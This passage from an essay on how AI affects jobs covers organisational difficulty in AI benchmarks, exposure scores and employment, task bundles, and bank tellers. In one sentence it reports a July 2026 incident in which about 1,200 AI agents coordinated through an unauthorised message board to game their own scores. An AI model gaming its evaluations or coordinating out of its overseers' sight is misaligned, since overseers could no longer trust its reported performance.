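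In February 2026, Brand and Burnham wrote that they expected high scores on self-contained tasks to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. They considered tests of AI doing tasks in isolation, whereas employees also have to deal with the organisation around them.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty, using the example of a human resources employee who has to determine the service date of each person who joined through a merger (the date from which the company counts their years of employment). *Technical* difficulty is how hard the task is for someone who already has the information, a clear objective and the authority to act. *Organisational* difficulty comes from having to get these from other people or reconcile what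 they provide.

A task list might record "determine service dates" as a single task. The calculation is easy, but the right answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. These sources may disagree, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline may affect whom the employee should ask first. If the calculation takes ten minutes and everything else takes three hours, an AI system that does only the calculation saves about 5 percent of the time.

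Technical and organisational difficulty can occur separately. For example, an engineering problem with a complete specification may be technically hard but organisationally simple. A clinical trial protocol for a new drug is hard in both ways.

Barres and colleagues then looked at whether AI benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, include organisational difficulty. They collected 522 prominent benchmarks from public indexes, major conferences and AI companies' reports on their own models. Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers that described them and looked for six features:

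- activities that depend on one another
- information that other people or systems hold
- limits on who may decide
- dependence on when other things happen
- conflicting interests
- conditions that change during the work

The model had to support every label with an exact quotation.

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks, or 23 percent, were described as having any of these features, and about half of the 118 as having only one. Authority usually meant a written policy, and working with colleagues was almost absent. The share described as having an organisational feature rose from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Barres and Barton work for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in new benchmarks, but their count does not depend on how well any model performs.

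Few benchmarks test organisational work, but this does not show that AI fails at it, and Barres and colleagues do not claim that it does. They cite an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to game their own scores. The incident shows that agents can organise work among themselves, though it is not a reason to trust them with a merger.

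The few direct tests suggest that organisational conditions make work harder for AI, but not impossible. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), AI agents met 76.7 percent of the criteria when experts had prepared a set of materials for each task, and 68.0 percent when the agents instead had everything the employee could see. They therefore kept most of their performance in the more realistic setting, though looking through files is only one part of organisational difficulty. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, with changing responsibilities and rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 other models each completed fewer than 20 percent.

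### Do exposed occupations lose jobs?

Some researchers have found that exposure scores predict employment, even if they predict little about whole projects. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dominski and Lee, who scored occupations' exposure to successive generations of AI and compared the scores with data from the US government's main employment survey. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and about 0.3 fewer hours of work a week.

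These estimates are so large that AI is unlikely to explain them fully. They imply that an occupation with 30 points more exposure than another would do 17 to 26 percentage points worse over two years. Interest rates were high during this period, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Both could have hurt occupations that happened to have high exposure scores.

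Frank and colleagues found that exposure scores often disagree, and also tested how well they predict unemployment risk. No single score predicted it well. A weighted combination of five scores explained 29.8 percent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region explained. The combination includes scores from before language models, so it may identify occupations that are vulnerable to several technologies rather than measure the effect of recent AI.

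*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the best-known evidence of harm to young workers. It uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for shocks that affected a whole firm, so a general slump in technology companies is a less convincing explanation. But firms that expect less growth may stop hiring beginners in some occupations before others, whether or not they use AI.

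In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a few percent. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for today's AI agents. Both studies could be right, because Danish and American employers may have responded differently, and an average over all workers can hide losses among beginners.

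Automation has a longer record in physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots. Yet robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

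So robots may not have caused much of the 50-year decline, which could instead have come from foreign competition or simpler machines. The 0.3 percent could also understate what robots have done, because tasks they took over long ago may have disappeared from the list. In either case, the gap between three-quarters and 0.3 percent shows that an exposure score is a poor predictor of what firms will buy.

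### When equal exposure leads to different results

Jobs with the same average exposure score can also differ in how that exposure is spread across tasks. Using résumés and job postings, Hampole and colleagues found that workers do better when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. For example, two jobs might each have four equal tasks and an average exposure of 0.25. In one, AI can do a quarter of every task. In the other, it can do all of one task and none of the rest, so the worker can move the freed time to the other three. In Hampole and colleagues' model, the workers in the two jobs are also identical.

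It also matters *which* tasks disappear. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work in both jobs, such as calculating, finding discrepancies and compiling tables. The table shows what happened between 1980 and 2018, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
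|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 31 percent. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number almost tripled.

Autor and Thompson explain this by the tasks that remained in each job. Suppose tasks require expertise on a scale from 1 to 5, and an accounting clerk and an inventory clerk each spend half their time on calculations at level 3. The accounting clerk's other work is at level 5 and the inventory clerk's is at level 1. When computers take over the calculations, the average level rises from 4 to 5 for the accounting clerk and falls from 2 to 1 for the inventory clerk. Both jobs would have an exposure score of 0.5, even though qualified accounting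 clerks become scarcer and qualified inventory clerks more plentiful.

To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were in meaning, which showed which tasks had disappeared or been added. They estimated expertise from the words in each description, because descriptions of specialised tasks tend to use field-specific words that are rare in ordinary writing. They then compared the changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations.

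Removing expert tasks from an occupation was associated with lower pay and more jobs, while removing inexpert tasks was associated with higher pay and fewer jobs. Separately, occupations whose number of tasks fell tended to lose jobs, but their pay did not fall. These results help explain why automating routine work often reduced employment without reducing wages, which had puzzled economists.

The explanation depends on the remaining tasks staying together. If a firm could give an accounting clerk's judgement work to its accountants, the clerk would not become more expert. The results are therefore some evidence that jobs are bundles, though they don't show whether doing one task improves another. Demand could also explain part of the pattern. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because more productive clerks had already met their clients'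 needs. The growth of large warehouses probably added many inventory jobs that were unrelated to lower expertise.

In *Whose job is safe from AI?*, the journalist Harford (2025) compares the spreadsheet with a headset that tells warehouse workers which item to collect next. The spreadsheet removed the dullest part of an accountant's job, but the headset took the last bit of thinking out of a job that was already dull.

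### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Automation can affect two people with the same job differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who are better at some of their tasks than others. When AI takes over a task, workers spend the freed time on the rest of the job in the same proportions as before. The effect on pay is

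change in log pay = share of time on the automated task × (skill at remaining tasks − skill at automated task)

Suppose two lawyers spend half their time reading documents and half with clients. One has a skill of 1.0 at reading and 0.6 with clients, and the other has the reverse, so they earn the same at first. If AI takes over the reading, the log pay of the lawyer who is better at reading changes by 0.5 × (0.6 − 1.0) = −0.2, a fall of 18 percent. The lawyer who is better with clients gains 22 percent. This formula leaves out the rise or fall in pay that automation also causes for everyone in the occupation.

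Researchers can't observe these skills directly, so Freund and Mann inferred them from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. If someone has worked as a software engineer and an economist, for example, their pay as an engineer helps show how well they code, and their pay as an economist then helps show how well they write. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. A single kind of task took up more than half the time in only 2 percent of occupations.

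They then assumed that AI would automate the share of each kind of task that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed. In the 2025 version, average pay rose in the most exposed occupations, but largely because different people worked in them. Office workers who were good at processing information, and had chosen their jobs for that reason, left and took large pay cuts. Some of those who stayed gained because they could spend more time on customers and coordination. The biggest gains went to newcomers whose weakness at the automated tasks had previously kept them out.

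The results changed in Freund and Mann (2026), an update that also lets the prices of different occupations' work adjust. Moderate exposure raised workers' pay on average, but high exposure lowered it. Both the largest gains and the largest losses were now among people who stayed in highly exposed occupations. Some of those who lost pay were stuck in their occupations because AI had also reduced what they could earn in the other jobs they were likely to take. Pay for social skills rose, pay for analytical skills fell, and low earners gained slightly more than high earners.

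These are projections of what would happen if AI automated certain tasks, not measurements of its effects so far. The model reproduces the rising value of social skills in past decades, which makes it more credible. But it assumes that people stay equally good at their remaining tasks after AI takes over others, so it can't account for the loss of understanding or practice that worries doctors and lawyers.

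### Bank tellers and demand

Bank tellers are the standard example of workers who kept their jobs after a machine took over one of their main tasks. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines from the 1970s on. In *Learning by Doing* (2015), the economist James Bessen reports that the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities. Together these changes almost cancelled out:

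(13 / 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

The number of tellers in urban branches would have fallen by about 7 percent instead of 35 percent. Tellers also spent more of their time selling services and dealing with customers. The growth happened partly because branches had become cheaper and partly because the United States had relaxed its limits on where banks could open them.

Teller employment has fallen by around a third since about 2010, as customers have moved to online and mobile banking. Cash machines took over a task inside the branch, but banking apps removed much of the reason to visit a branch at all, so the decline is not evidence that tellers' remaining tasks had become easier to separate from each other. Translators and travel agents also lost work when customers could get the whole product without them.

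Because demand changes too, a fall in employment does not show whether tasks were separable. In the contract example from the beginning, a firm's lawyers spend nine hours on each of 100 contracts. Here are four ways for their hours to fall by a quarter, from 900 to 675:

| What happens | Contracts | Lawyers' hours per contract | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the reading and research, and the lawyers do the rest as well as before | 135 | 5 | 675 |
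| AI does the reading and research, but the lawyers then need longer to negotiate and advise | 100 | 6.75 | 675 |
| AI handles a quarter of the contracts from start to finish | 75 | 9 | 675 |
| Nobody uses AI, and clients make fewer deals | 75 | 9 | 675 |

The tasks are separable only in the first case, where demand rises by more than a third and the firm still needs fewer lawyers. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the before-and-after records that Gans recommends keeping for each task, and a list of the contracts the lawyers no longer saw.
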